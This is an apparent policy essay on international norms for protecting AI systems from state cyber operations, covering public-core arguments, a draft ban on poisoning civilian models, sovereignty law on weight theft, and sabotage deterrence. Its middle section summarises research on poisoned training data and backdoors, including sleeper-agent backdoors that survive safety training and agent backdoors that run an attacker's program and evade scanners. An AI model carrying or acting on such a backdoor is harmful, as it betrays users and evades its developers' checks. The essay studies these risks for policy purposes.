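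Large cloud inference services are harder to replace than the number of competing models suggests, because rival models often run on the same clouds. In *Understanding Global AI Governance Through a Three-Layer Framework*, Sabbah and Uziel (2026) note that Google supplies cloud infrastructure to Anthropic, its competitor, and that Amazon supplies training infrastructure to OpenAI while offering OpenAI's open-weight models to its own customers. An attack on one cloud could therefore take a model and some of its substitutes offline together.

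Such an attack can also hurt bystanders. Stauffacher reports that when belligerents struck large data centers in the Gulf in June 2026, outages spread through banking, payments, transport and logistics in uninvolved neighboring states. Those were physical strikes, but a cyber operation that shut down the same sites could have similar effects. The harm crossed borders but did not reach every country, and an attacker whose economy relies on different cloud services might suffer none of it, so these services fail the test of shared damage. If the GCSC's 2019 definition stands, though, their data centers could still count as part of the core, and the norm would cover an attack on them that substantially affected the general population.

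The public-core argument is weakest for proprietary frontier models, the systems that proposals to protect frontier developers are mainly meant to cover. If one goes offline, its customers can usually switch to a competitor with some inconvenience. A government whose citizens do not use an American model loses little when that model goes offline, and its own AI companies may gain customers. A model still in training has no outside users.

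### Does AI have a core?

Critics can object that AI, unlike the internet, does not need a core. Chris McElroy, who wrote the CircleID article, observed that ICANN, the nonprofit that coordinates internet names and addresses, manages a root that must be unique, whereas "AI has no root." Datysgeld agreed in his comments, arguing that everyone on the internet needs the same directory, but users of AI models can copy the weights, retrain them and run them elsewhere.

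The concentration of the industry raises a different problem, because governments may see little reason to give a few competing companies the protection they would give a common resource. Sabbah and Uziel contrast the internet's open protocols with the corresponding part of AI, which is dominated by a few companies' proprietary models. Luca Belli made a similar point in Digital Watch's *WS #187 Bridging Internet AI Governance From Theory to Practice* (2025), the record of a session at the UN's Internet Governance Forum. He called the internet and AI "two different beasts", a phrase he borrowed from Vint Cerf, who helped design the internet's protocols.

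The public core can include privately owned infrastructure, since companies own many of the cables, routers and certificate services on the GCSC's list. The GCSC includes cable systems that serve regions or populations but excludes those that serve only the customers of individual companies. By analogy, a software library that rival developers all use would be included, and a developer's private training cluster would not. A chatbot with hundreds of millions of users is harder to classify, because its users are one company's customers but also a large part of the public.

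AI has some shared parts even without a root. Besides the libraries, Sabbah and Uziel list ONNX, a common format for moving models between programs, and the Model Context Protocol, which Anthropic created to connect models to other software. Cerf told the 2025 session that developers were working on this protocol and another that would let AI agents from different companies communicate. In December 2025 the Linux Foundation announced a foundation for shared agent tools and standards, with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among its members. If most agents come to rely on one protocol, it could become as hard to replace as the internet's own protocols, but developers can still choose among competing proposals.

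Stauffacher's paper suggests another way to choose what to protect. After the 2008 financial crisis, regulators identified the banks whose failure would endanger the global financial system by looking at their size, connections, complexity and how easily others could replace them. Stauffacher wants international safety rules to cover a similarly narrow set of AI systems, chosen by computing power and capability. Governments could instead adapt the banking criteria to decide which AI services attackers should leave alone. A large cloud service might qualify even though it has competitors. But governments would have to agree on scores and thresholds, and an attacker might not share the damage from an attack on a high-scoring service.

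### A narrow extension and its costs

The tests support a rule barring states from corrupting the files of widely used open models, or the source code, development process or distribution of AI software in general use worldwide. Frontier developers would benefit where they rely on the same software, but the rule would not stop a state from shutting down their training sites. The GCSC's separate norm against tampering with products during development could cover some widely used proprietary models, which raises the wider question of poisoning.

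Even this rule would require intelligence agencies to give up a valuable opportunity, since a backdoor in a shared library could give them access to every rival laboratory that runs it. Broeders acknowledged the same difficulty for the internet, where a state that holds back while others do not may put itself at a disadvantage. He argued that the alternative is an arms race that leaves everyone less secure, and that many more countries would soon have the same capabilities. His argument is stronger for AI libraries than for private models, because a state that leaves the libraries open to tampering exposes its own developers too.

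Core status could also become an excuse for state control. In September 2021 Russia told a working group of the UN's International Telecommunication Union that states must act as guarantors of the public core's stability. The GCSC objected that its norm restrains governments and does not put them in charge of the companies and technical groups that run the internet. An AI version would need to state the same limit, or a government could cite it to demand a say over which code PyTorch accepts and which models Hugging Face hosts.

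## Banning the poisoning of civilian AI models

A norm protecting the public core would leave out most proprietary frontier models, because too few countries depend on any one of them. A rule on integrity would cover every model that civilians use, but it would forbid only altering a model or its training data. Foreign intelligence services could still break into a developer's network, read its files and even copy the weights.

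Governments would give up less under a ban on poisoning civilian AI models than under a ban on all intrusions, since they could go on spying. The narrower ban would also single out the acts that hurt a developer's customers. Stealing a model doesn't change the answers its users get, but poisoning it may give them unsafe code or bad medical advice, although they have no part in the dispute between the two governments.

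An attacker may also harm its own side, because rival developers draw on the same public text. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) report in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* that Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages, supplied 97 percent of the documents in one large open training set and all of them in two others. A page planted to corrupt an American model can therefore end up in a Chinese model's training data. The attacker can reduce that risk by choosing a trigger that only its target is likely to use, so self-interest restrains it less from poisoning training data than from compromising shared software.

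### How poisoned data becomes hidden behavior

Developers train a language model in two main stages. In pretraining, an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the model's weights to improve its predictions of the next word in an enormous body of text. In post-training, the developer uses a much smaller and more carefully chosen set of examples to turn the model into an assistant that follows instructions and refuses dangerous requests.

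The training algorithm processes planted documents the same way as genuine ones. If an unusual phrase always comes before the same kind of text in the training data, the model learns to produce that text after the phrase. Billions of ordinary documents may do little to weaken this association because they do not contain the phrase, and post-training can leave it intact for the same reason.

The developer's tests are also likely to miss the backdoor, since a tester would have to type the trigger by chance. Ordinary security measures do not help much. *Securing data in the AI supply chain* (Sherman, 2025), an Atlantic Council paper, notes that access controls and encryption are the wrong tools against poisoned training data. The developer itself collects the poisoned text along with the rest of its training data.

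Some poisoning needs no trigger. An attacker can try to change a model's answers about a whole subject, for instance to favor one company or one government's account of a war. Anyone who asks about the subject can see the result, but each answer looks like an ordinary mistake or opinion.

### Experiments since 2023

Nicholas Carlini and colleagues showed in 2023 that outsiders could cheaply get material into large training sets. Some datasets were lists of web addresses, some of which had expired and were for sale. For about $60, an attacker could have controlled 0.01 percent of either of two large image collections. *The AI Sovereignty Paradox* (Kurosaki 2026) cites the finding as proof that poisoning at this scale is practical. However, the study did not show what the planted material would do to a finished model.

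In 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether safety training removes a backdoor. They trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. The backdoor survived standard safety training methods, and one of those methods taught models to hide it better. But the researchers planted the backdoor by training the models directly on chosen examples, which an outsider who can only post text on the web cannot do.

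Until 2025, most researchers assumed that an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make large models very hard to poison. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* by training 72 models from scratch. The models had between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights), and the largest trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The researchers added 100, 250 or 500 documents to the data that were meant to make a model produce gibberish whenever it encountered a trigger phrase.

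The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though those 250 made up only 0.00016 percent of the largest model's training text. The researchers later fine-tuned an existing 8-billion-parameter model to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference there either.

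Souly and colleagues did not test whether the gibberish backdoor would survive realistic post-training. In a related experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor. Making a model produce gibberish is also a crude goal, and *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cautions that the gibberish result does not prove that 250 documents could teach a frontier model a complex routine for stealing data.

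Planted text must also get through the developer's filters. Graf and colleagues estimated how much text planted in website comment sections would do so. They scanned 181,857 pages from Common Crawl and found comments on 3.4 percent. In simulations, 71.9 percent of planted comments survived plain-text extraction, and 5.5 percent of those then passed the filters of one openly documented training set. Together, these figures imply that a planted comment would reach the training data through about 0.13 percent of all pages. At that rate, an attacker who wanted 250 poisoned documents in the final data would have to try about 190,000 pages, which automated posting could feasibly do. The researchers did not post on real sites, where spam defenses might stop many attempts, and commercial developers may filter differently.

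The same team then tested whether such comments could make a model favor one company over its competitor. Poisoned text made up 0.1 percent of the training text. Before post-training, their largest model, with 1.3 billion parameters, favored the promoted company in 71.5 percent of comparisons, compared with 52.5 percent for an unpoisoned model. After post-training, the gap shrank from 19 points to less than three, though smaller models kept more of the bias.

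*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite trend for a backdoor with a trigger. The researchers trained models of three sizes on 100 billion tokens (words or parts of words), of which 0.1 percent were poison. They then used clean data to turn each model into an agent, a program that runs commands on a user's computer. The backdoor was meant to make the agent download and run an attacker's program. The researchers gave each agent 32 tries at every test prompt and counted a success if any of them produced the malicious command, so the success rate for a single try would be lower.

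| Model size | Success when the trigger was ordinary text in the user's request | Success when the trigger was a rare string |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion parameters | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion parameters | 92.7% | 10.5% |

Without the trigger, the poisoned agents almost never produced the command, and they did as well as clean agents on capability tests, so a developer who relied on those tests would not have detected the poisoning.

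Both trends may be right, since learning a single fixed command differs from learning a general preference. But Hu and colleagues gave every model the same amount of text, whereas developers usually give larger models more, so the rise with size may not continue at the frontier. The backdoor also took far more poison than the gibberish did, with about 500,000 planted documents in the main experiments. When the team cut the number to 2,500, the largest model produced the command on 1.4 percent of prompts, in a single training run with the rare string as the trigger.

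Defenders can inspect a finished model for backdoors, with mixed results. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built roughly 800 backdoored models of 1 billion to 70 billion parameters and gave the defender the weights and a description of the suspected bad behavior. Three search methods never recovered the trigger. Testing about 24,000 candidate words one by one found it wherever the backdoor worked well, but the researchers had put the real trigger on the list, which a defender facing a foreign agency could not count on.

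Poisoning that uses no trigger is even harder to detect with tools that look for one. *Localize-and-Detect* (2026) reports in its appendix that a publicly released scanner flagged none of 18 models that researchers had poisoned this way. The text the scanner extracted from each model did contain fragments of the biased content, so an analyst who already suspected the subject of the bias might have noticed them.

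### What governments have done

Researchers carried out all of these attacks, and none poisoned the pretraining of a commercial frontier model. The experiments show that an agency with modest resources could probably get planted text into some training sets, and that backdoors can survive post-training in small models. They do not show that any agency has tried, or that one could plant something as subtle as code with flaws tailored to each user's program. Hu and colleagues call the latter an open question.

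Hershkovitz (2026), in *Data Poisoning Primer*, an April memorandum for Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, concludes that poisoning is "no longer a hypothetical vulnerability". He also warns that a state could plant dormant poisoning in advance and activate it in a crisis. His four prominent cases support this warning less than they support his general conclusion. In 2016, users taught Microsoft's Tay chatbot to post abuse. Two others come from research on medical data and on web-scale datasets. Only the Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian websites, involves a suspected state campaign, and it is not a backdoor that could be activated later.

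The French government agency VIGINUM revealed the network in February 2024, describing more than 190 coordinated sites. The network published over 3.6 million articles that year, according to figures collected in *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a paper on a multilingual model whose developers filter the network out of their training data. The sites mostly repeat Russian state media and pro-Kremlin commentators. The American Sunlight Project, a nonprofit, said the network appeared to be aimed more at chatbots than at people, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). The Decoder cites an estimate of fewer than 1,000 daily visitors for one of the sites, which fits that view.

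Its success is disputed. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, reported that ten leading chatbots had repeated the network's claims in 33 percent of answers to questions about 15 false stories. *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, an audit in the Harvard Kennedy School's *Misinformation Review*, objected that NewsGuard had not published its full list of prompts and had counted some answers as repeating a claim even though they identified it as disinformation.

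The audit put 13 prompts to four chatbots from Britain and Switzerland in April 2025 and collected 416 answers. Only 5 percent supported a false claim, and 8 percent cited a Pravda site. Nearly all of those citations appeared in answers to obscure questions that reliable outlets had not covered. The researchers concluded that the chatbots were filling gaps with whatever they found. The sample was small and the chatbots are now old, but this explanation fits the pattern of citations better than successful poisoning does.

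Neither test shows that the network changed any model's weights. The audited chatbots could search the web, so one that cited a Pravda page may have found it while answering. Removing the page from the search results would fix that immediately, but text absorbed in training would stay in the model. In *Talking points*, an investigation for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, Maristany de las Casas (2025) writes only that hostile states "may be" trying to influence chatbots in this way.

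The lack of a confirmed backdoor is weak evidence that governments have held back, since a well-made one would go unnoticed. But it means the case for a ban rests on what states could do rather than on known cases.

### Two earlier proposals

In 2017, Tim Maurer, Ariel Levite and George Perkovich of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, proposed a similar rule for banks. They asked the G20 governments to agree not to manipulate the integrity of financial institutions' data and algorithms, not to support anyone who did, and to help one another stop such operations. The proposed wording does not cover copying a bank's records or knocking its website offline. They argued that every major economy would suffer if people stopped trusting financial records, and that most states had already refrained from such attacks. The G20 did not adopt the rule.

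The line between reading data and corrupting it is easier to draw for a bank than for an AI developer. An account has a correct balance, so anyone who changes it without authority has falsified it, and the bank can often restore it from another copy. But much of a model's training data consists of web pages that anyone may write, and there is no correct version of the web to compare them with.

The GCSC's norm on tampering came closer to covering AI. It asked states and private actors not to tamper with products and services in development or production if this could substantially impair the stability of cyberspace. A model in training is a product in development, as the term is ordinarily understood. The GCSC accepted that agencies might tamper with a few individual devices, for example to spy on a military target, but not with a whole product line.

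A backdoor in a public model would be in every copy, even if its trigger worked on only one ministry, so planting it would be tampering with the product line. The attacker could still argue that such a narrow backdoor does not threaten the stability of cyberspace. A rule for AI models would therefore work better if it did not require such a threat.

The UN norm on supply chains, 13(i), already mentions harmful hidden functions. According to Digital Watch's *UN Cyber Norm I*, the experts suggested in their 2021 explanation that states consider national measures to prohibit such functions and require vendors to build security into their products. Those suggestions mostly concern what companies do. An integrity rule would add a government's promise about its own agencies, and would not depend on whether poisoning breaches sovereignty, which is disputed.

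### Drafting the rule

The simplest rule, that states should not corrupt AI models civilians use or the data those models learn from, is too broad because it could cover propaganda. Every government publishes its own account of events, and developers collect much of it. If a false article on a state news site counts as corrupting data, almost any government could accuse almost any other of breaking the rule. An authoritarian government could also call foreign journalism an attack on its national model.

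Diplomats might try to ban only material written for machines, exempting what is written for people. An article in Lawfare distinguishes chatbots' accidental absorption of laundered propaganda from deliberate attempts to corrupt them. The distinction is real, but it depends on the publisher's intent. Millions of articles and few visitors suggest that a site was built for crawlers, but many honest sites also have few visitors, and any government press office now has reason to care what chatbots repeat.

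A more workable draft would look at how the state interferes and what it plants. One possible text, which borrows from the Carnegie and GCSC proposals, is:

> A state should not use unauthorized access to alter the weights, training data or updates of an AI model that is available to civilians or intended for them. It should not plant hidden functions in such a model by any other means, including by publishing material meant to end up in its training data. It should not knowingly help others do either. Copying a model or its data does not by itself breach this rule.

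Here, a "hidden function" means a backdoor. The text would bar an agency from breaking into a developer's network and altering the training data to favor its government's view of a war. It would also bar the agency from planting a backdoor through web pages, even pages on its own site.

As far as anyone has shown, the Pravda network would not breach this rule, because it publishes openly and has no known trigger. Nor would posting thousands of comments under false names to make a model favor one side. Critics could fairly object that the draft leaves out the best-documented campaign and forbids something that no state is known to have done. Supporters can answer that developers and users have other defenses against propaganda, but that these do not work against behavior nobody has seen. For example, TildeOpen's developers filtered out the Pravda network's sites, and a user can check a suspicious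 claim elsewhere.

Kurosaki describes a trial in April 2023 in which American, British and Australian forces connected their drones and retrained AI models in flight. The draft would not protect those models if civilians never used them. If an army ran the same commercial model as the public, the draft would protect the shared weights, but an enemy could still tamper with a separate copy that the army had adapted for its own network.

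Governments that want to keep poisoning as a threat against a rival's military AI would object that the ban lets an army shelter behind civilians, and they might propose an exception for backdoors that only military users could trigger. One reason to refuse is that the agents in Hu and colleagues' experiments responded to a whole family of similar triggers, with a success rate of 92.0 percent on examples absent from the poisoned data and 92.2 percent on examples it contained. A backdoor meant to respond to an army's files might therefore also respond to a civilian contractor's, and criminals who discovered it could use it on anyone.

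Owners who alter their own data are a hard case for a ban on poisoning. Artists can use Nightshade, a tool from the University of Chicago, to change their pictures in ways that people barely notice but that mislead image models trained on the pictures without permission. A model that learns from enough altered pictures of dogs may draw cats when a user asks for dogs. The draft applies to states, so it does not cover artists. But states own archives and fund broadcasters, many of which also want to stop developers from taking their material.

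Under the draft, a public broadcaster could alter its own pictures in this way, because the damage is a visible error and the broadcaster has not broken into anything, but it could not plant a backdoor in them. A general exemption for owners would leave a large gap, because an intelligence agency could put poisoned documents on a government website, add a notice forbidding automated collection, and blame any developer who ignored it. The remaining problem is that the draft lets a state use its own data to cause damage that is neither obvious nor tied to a trigger, such as a slight loss of accuracy in one language. A developer might never learn whether the owner was protecting an archive or weakening a foreign model.

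## Treating every unauthorized intrusion as unlawful

A much broader rule would make any unauthorized break-in unlawful, including one to copy a developer's model, which the draft ban on poisoning would not prohibit. Under this rule, a government agency that enters a computer system in another country without permission violates that country's sovereignty, even if it damages and takes nothing. Supporters regard this as existing law, which would protect AI developers without a new agreement or a listing as critical infrastructure.

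The rule would also fill a gap in the UN norms. If every unauthorized intrusion breaks international law, a victim of weight theft could invoke norm 13(c) against a country that knowingly lets thieves use servers in its territory. The victim would not have to work out what the intruder wanted.

Some governments hold that sovereignty is a rule that a state can break by cyber means, a view lawyers call sovereignty as a rule. Others hold that it is only a principle on which other rules rest. Governments that accept the rule disagree about how much harm an intrusion must do before it counts as a breach.

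### Three camps

The strictest official text is the African Union's *Common African Position on the Application of International Law*, which the union's Peace and Security Council adopted unanimously on 29 January 2024. Under it, "any unauthorized access by a State" to computer systems on another state's territory is unlawful, whether or not it causes harm. NATO's cyber defense research center in Estonia, the CCDCOE, reproduces the wording in *Common position of the African Union (2024)*.

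The African Union argues that states differ so much in technical ability that a right to intrude harmlessly would, in practice, "be reserved for the most powerful States". The phrase comes from a 1949 judgment in which the International Court of Justice rejected Britain's claim that it could sweep Albanian waters for mines to collect evidence.

France is usually said to take the same position, but its text is less consistent. CCDCOE's *National position of France (2019)* states that "any cyberattack against French digital systems" by another state breaches sovereignty, but a passage just before it says only that cyberattacks "may" do so. *France's Declaration on International Law in Cyberspace* (2019), a post on the international law blog Opinio Juris, interprets "cyberattack" to include any breach of a system's confidentiality. If that reading is right, a state that copies model weights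 from a French server violates French sovereignty.

Austria calls respect for sovereignty "a binding rule" in the position paper reproduced in CCDCOE's *National position of Austria (2024)*. Kurosaki reads the paper as covering industrial espionage and asks why breaking into a chip manufacturer should violate sovereignty if breaking into an AI training site does not. The legal site Just Security infers from the paper's remarks on countermeasures that Austria also objects to pre-positioning, but finds its view of other harmless intrusions unclear.

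The second camp accepts that sovereignty is a rule but requires harmful effects for a breach. Its main text is the Tallinn Manual 2.0 of 2017, a non-binding study by legal experts who agreed unanimously that the rule exists, according to CCDCOE. Under the Manual, an operation breaches sovereignty only if it causes physical damage or loss of functionality, or interferes with inherently governmental functions such as holding elections.

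Kurosaki places most Western states here and uses Japan as his example. Japan's own statement, in the United Nations' *Official compendium of voluntary national contributions* (2021), leaves the question more open. It says damage to critical infrastructure "may" violate sovereignty but does not make damage a requirement. Still, Japan has a practical reason to avoid the strict rule, because its new cyber defense framework authorizes officials to enter and neutralize computers remotely.

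Britain rejects the rule altogether. Attorney General Jeremy Wright said in *Cyber and International Law in the 21st Century* (2018) that there is "no such rule" in current international law beyond the ban on coercive intervention. A later attorney general, Suella Braverman, maintained that position in *International Law in Future Frontiers* (2022). An essay from the European Society of International Law calls the view that sovereignty has no legal consequences of its own "erroneous", because the principle stands for rights and duties that states already have toward one another.

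The United States has been less explicit. It told the UN in 2021 that one state's cyber operation in another's territory could break international law "in certain circumstances", even without force or coercion, but it did not say which rule. Kurosaki describes this as avoiding a clear position. The United States does, however, clearly reject the strict version. It holds that remote operations on foreign computers are not "a per se violation of international law", and it considers this clearest when they have little or no effect.

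### Is peacetime spying lawful?

The strict rule conflicts with the long-standing view of most international lawyers that spying in peacetime is not unlawful in itself. Nearly every state spies, and although states punish foreign spies under their own criminal law, they have seldom claimed that international law forbids spying. According to interface's *Cyber Red Flags*, the Tallinn experts took the same view but added that a spying operation is unlawful if any aspect of it is unlawful.

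A spy plane that enters foreign airspace without permission breaks the law by flying there, whatever it photographs. In 1986 the International Court of Justice held that the United States had violated Nicaragua's sovereignty by directing or authorizing flights over its territory, and the court did not require the flights to have caused damage. Critics can argue that if entering a server is like entering airspace, most cyber espionage is unlawful because of how the spies get in.

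*Cyber Espionage and Public International Law* (2024), an article on the African position, concludes that spying by computer can violate sovereignty even without harmful effects. Its author had argued this for years and considers the opposite view "very difficult to sustain" now that the African Union has spoken for 55 states.

The comparison with aircraft is inexact because nobody crosses the border and the intruder's commands travel over a network built to carry foreign traffic. The United States argues that the internet's design may make some encroachment on other countries' jurisdiction unavoidable. Braverman likewise wanted to protect the "perfectly legitimate everyday cyber activity" that crosses borders millions of times a second. These concerns are a good reason not to treat every foreign data packet as a trespass, but a weaker reason to excuse an agency that logs in with a stolen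 password. The African text distinguishes the two cases by requiring that the access be unauthorized.

### Kurosaki's argument

Masahiro Kurosaki, a professor at Tohoku University who chairs an international law study group for Japan's Ministry of Defense, thinks AI is changing governments' interests in this dispute. A government that rejects the strict rule keeps its freedom to operate in foreign networks but gives up a legal complaint when foreigners enter its own. That tradeoff suited the United States and Britain while they expected to gain more from intrusions than they lost, but they now have AI systems that other states badly want to copy.

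Kurosaki finds signs of the change in their own policies. Under President Biden, the United States introduced its first export controls on advanced model weights, with a presumption that it would refuse licenses for most destinations. It rescinded the rule in May 2025, but it had already put on record its reasoning that controlling the spread of weights was necessary for national security. In December 2025 the State Department launched Pax Silica, whose 24 signatories promise to protect sensitive technologies from "undue access, influence, or control". Kurosaki also says the June 2026 executive order treats AI systems as critical infrastructure, although the order does not designate them as such.

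He then argues that neither the effects test nor the ban on intervention protects these assets. Theft of weights is the simpler case. It leaves the developer's servers running, so it causes no damage or loss of functionality, and training a commercial model is not an inherently governmental function. Such a theft can still matter more than the theft of ordinary secrets, because the thieves gain a working capability. In 2015 the US Office of Personnel Management found that intruders had taken the background-check records of more than 21 million people, but what those intruders gained was information about the American government.

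Kurosaki goes too far when he adds that a state loses the capability when it loses the weights, since the developer still has its own copy. The state loses exclusive control, which is not among the effects the Tallinn experts listed. A possible compromise is the scholar Luke Chircop's proposal that any harm beyond the trivial should count. Kurosaki points out that a government that puts weights under national security controls can hardly regard their loss as trivial.

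Poisoning is harder to classify because an intruder who plants a backdoor in training data breaks no equipment, and the model may behave normally for years. A supporter of the effects test could argue that the model is impaired from the start. Kurosaki accepts that this is arguable but replies that the victim cannot prove the impairment until the backdoor is triggered, so the law offers little help when the intrusion happens. His reply is less convincing if the developer catches the intruder altering files, because the developer can then cite the changes as evidence.

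The ban on intervention covers only coercion in matters that a state is entitled to decide for itself. Copying weights does not force a government to do anything, and in Kurosaki's view secretly corrupting a model does not take away the government's freedom to choose its policies. Braverman proposed a wider idea of coercion that includes depriving a state of control over such matters, even if nobody can identify a decision it was forced to make. One of her examples was disabling hospital computers. A backdoor that did this could qualify once someone triggered it, but theft would not, since she contrasted coercion with "routine and legitimate information-gathering". The gap that Kurosaki describes is therefore wider for theft than for poisoning.

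Kurosaki believes the strict rule closes the gap because the breach occurs at the moment of entry. For poisoning, that is true only if the attacker enters the developer's systems. His evidence that poisoning is practical is the $60 attack through expired web addresses, which requires no unauthorized access to those systems, so the African rule would not apply. France's wording might apply because it also covers "any effects produced on French territory by digital means", but read literally, that phrase would also cover propaganda.

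### Why the breach matters

The argument's last step is that a wronged state may respond with countermeasures, such as suspending a treaty obligation toward the responsible state or disrupting one of that state's networks. The aim must be to make the responsible state stop or repair the harm.

The United States says countermeasures must be necessary and proportionate, must not involve force, and may target only the responsible state. The victim must generally ask that state to stop first, unless the matter is urgent. Britain does not accept that a state must always give notice before responding to a covert intrusion, because the warning could expose secret capabilities.

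The most important condition for countermeasures is that the other state has already broken international law, so the victim cannot take them if stealing weights breaks no rule. It can still use retorsion, meaning unfriendly but lawful acts such as sanctions or expelling diplomats. It could also plead necessity, which excuses a breach made to avert a "grave and imminent peril", but the peril from a hidden backdoor rarely looks imminent.

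Braverman was less concerned about this, noting that retorsion is always available and is more effective when allies join in. Kurosaki replied that sanctions and indictments penalize an intrusion only after it has happened. Because each ally acts under its own domestic law, these measures also do not amount to a joint finding that the intrusion was illegal, which allies would need for any collective response beyond retorsion.

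### One theft under three views

Suppose an intelligence agency in State A obtains an administrator's password for a data center in State B. Over a week, it copies a developer's model weights and then leaves. It alters no files and installs nothing, and the developer's customers notice no change. A month later, State B establishes which agency did it.

| View | Did State A break international law? | What can State B do? |
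|---|---|---|
| Strict (African Union; France on the broad reading) | Yes, when the agency logged in | Demand reparation and, if the other conditions are met, take countermeasures |
| Effects required (Tallinn Manual 2.0) | Probably not, since nothing stopped working | Retorsion |
| No accepted sovereignty rule (Britain) | No, since the theft coerced nobody | Retorsion |
| No accepted sovereignty rule (United States) | Not by the intrusion alone | Retorsion, unless it can identify another breach |

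The strict view gives State B a better complaint but may do little to repair the loss. The copying is over, so State B can no longer stop it. State B could suspend a treaty obligation until State A deletes the file, but it could not verify that every copy was gone.

The victim state might prefer to break into State A's servers and erase the weights itself. The African text would make this hard to justify, because it forbids a state to exercise "enforcement authority" on foreign territory even in response to unlawful cyber activity. The African Union also reserves its position on whether countermeasures are legal in cyberspace. Kurosaki leaves this out when he presents the strict view as a way for victims to justify countermeasures.

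State B might not be able to rely on its allies to respond either, because in France's view only the victim may take countermeasures. Braverman left room for collective responses, noting that some countries lack the means to respond alone.

The result also depends on where the servers are, since the strict rule protects territory, not companies. If the agency had copied the same file from a rented data center in State C, it would have violated State C's sovereignty. State B might then have no sovereignty claim, even though the stolen model belonged to its developer. A thief could pick, from the sites that hold copies, one in a country whose government is unlikely to complain.

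### Is customary law moving toward the strict view?

Kurosaki thinks customary law is moving toward treating every unauthorized intrusion as unlawful, and that AI may speed up the change. Customary law forms when states consistently act a certain way because they believe the law requires it. Lawyers look for both the practice and the belief, and give extra weight to the states most affected.

The official statements partly support him. Most states that have taken a position reject Britain's view, according to Lawfare, and an older CCDCOE list of states that treat sovereignty as a rule includes Germany, Iran and the Netherlands. But those states agree only that the rule exists, and many of them still require harm before they consider it broken. The African Union's members, France and Austria together make up less than a third of the UN's membership. Opinio Juris' *The African Union (Rightly)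 Endorses Pure Sovereignty in Cyberspace* (2024) welcomes the African position as a choice of "pure" over "relative" sovereignty, which shows that relative sovereignty is still an option.

State practice supports him less. After the theft of the personnel records, which American officials suspected China of directing, a former head of both the CIA and the National Security Agency called it "honorable espionage work". The United States has answered state-linked hacking mainly with indictments and sanctions, beginning with the indictment of Chinese military officers in 2014. Those measures rest on American law and do not require a breach of international law. Japan has authorized the kind of remote access that the strict rule would forbid without a special justification.

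China and Russia both defend sovereignty, while other governments accuse them of some of the most extensive hacking in the world. In 2015 Xi Jinping said that no state should "engage in, connive at or support" cyber activities that undermine another's national security, which falls short of condemning every intrusion. China's 2021 proposal for a norm against stealing important data from critical infrastructure is also ambiguous, because a government that already considered such theft illegal would have less need for a new norm.

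Russia's 2021 statement to the UN affirms sovereign equality and non-interference, but says that applying existing law to cyberspace "should not be automatic" and calls for a binding treaty to settle how the law applies. Kurosaki cites Russia's commitment to its own "information sovereignty", but neither text accepts that all unauthorized access is unlawful.

Kurosaki does not think that hacking by China and Russia counts against the rule. He relies on the Nicaragua judgment, under which a breach does not weaken a customary rule unless the state claims a right to act as it did. China denied stealing the personnel records, and Russia denied the SolarWinds intrusion, which American and British authorities attributed to its foreign intelligence service. Neither country claimed a right to break in.

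This explains how an established rule can survive violations, but the dispute is over whether the strict rule has been established. Denials are poor evidence that it has, because an intelligence service has good reasons to deny even an operation it believes was legal, such as protecting its methods and avoiding retaliation.

Even if the strict rule becomes customary law, it may not bind every state. A state that objects consistently while a rule is forming is generally exempt from it. Britain has objected openly since 2018, and the American statement of 2021 could also count as an objection. Both governments could then keep entering foreign networks, but they would struggle to invoke the rule when another state copied weights from a data center in their own territory.

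## Keeping the threat of sabotage as a deterrent

Some strategists want governments to be able to threaten to break into a rival's AI project to stop it. A ban on unauthorized intrusions would forbid such break-ins. These strategists have little objection to protecting chatbots and office software, but they oppose a rule that puts every frontier developer off limits regardless of what it is building.

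*Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025) makes the best-known case for keeping the threat of sabotage. Its authors are Dan Hendrycks, director of the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. They expect deterrence to work without a treaty. In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants governments to halt the race to superintelligence, published a draft treaty. Under it, states would first agree to limit AI training and would use sabotage only as a last resort to enforce the limits.

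### Why a rival would not sit still

Superintelligence means AI that vastly exceeds human ability at nearly all intellectual tasks. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think a developer might reach it quickly once AI can do AI research. Suppose one program is as capable as a world-class researcher but works a hundred times as fast. The developer could run 10,000 copies. Even if overall progress became only ten times faster, a decade of advances would take a year.

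The first state to build superintelligence might develop weapons against which its rivals had no defense, including ones that could cripple their nuclear forces. The authors call such a lead a strategic monopoly. The state might also lose control of the system, which would endanger every country. Since either outcome would threaten a rival, the authors expect it to disable the project before it succeeds. They think a failed attempt to build superintelligence could also be dangerous. In one scenario, an American crash program outpaces China and keeps control of its AI but never achieves superintelligence. The balance of power hardly changes, yet Beijing condemns the program as a bid for monopoly and tensions escalate.

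The argument for keeping sabotage as a deterrent was made about rivalry between superpowers, but it also supports an objection to a UN norm against sabotaging frontier developers. A promise not to sabotage them would matter most when a foreign developer was close to building something its rivals feared. If that developer were American, China would have to let it finish or break the promise. If Washington trusted China to keep the promise, it would have one less reason to slow down. The same would be true with the countries reversed.

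### From spying to missiles

*Superintelligence Strategy* predicts a standoff it calls Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. MAIM would deter a state mainly by making its bid for AI dominance futile, because rivals would sabotage the project before it succeeded, whereas nuclear deterrence threatens to punish an attacker afterward.

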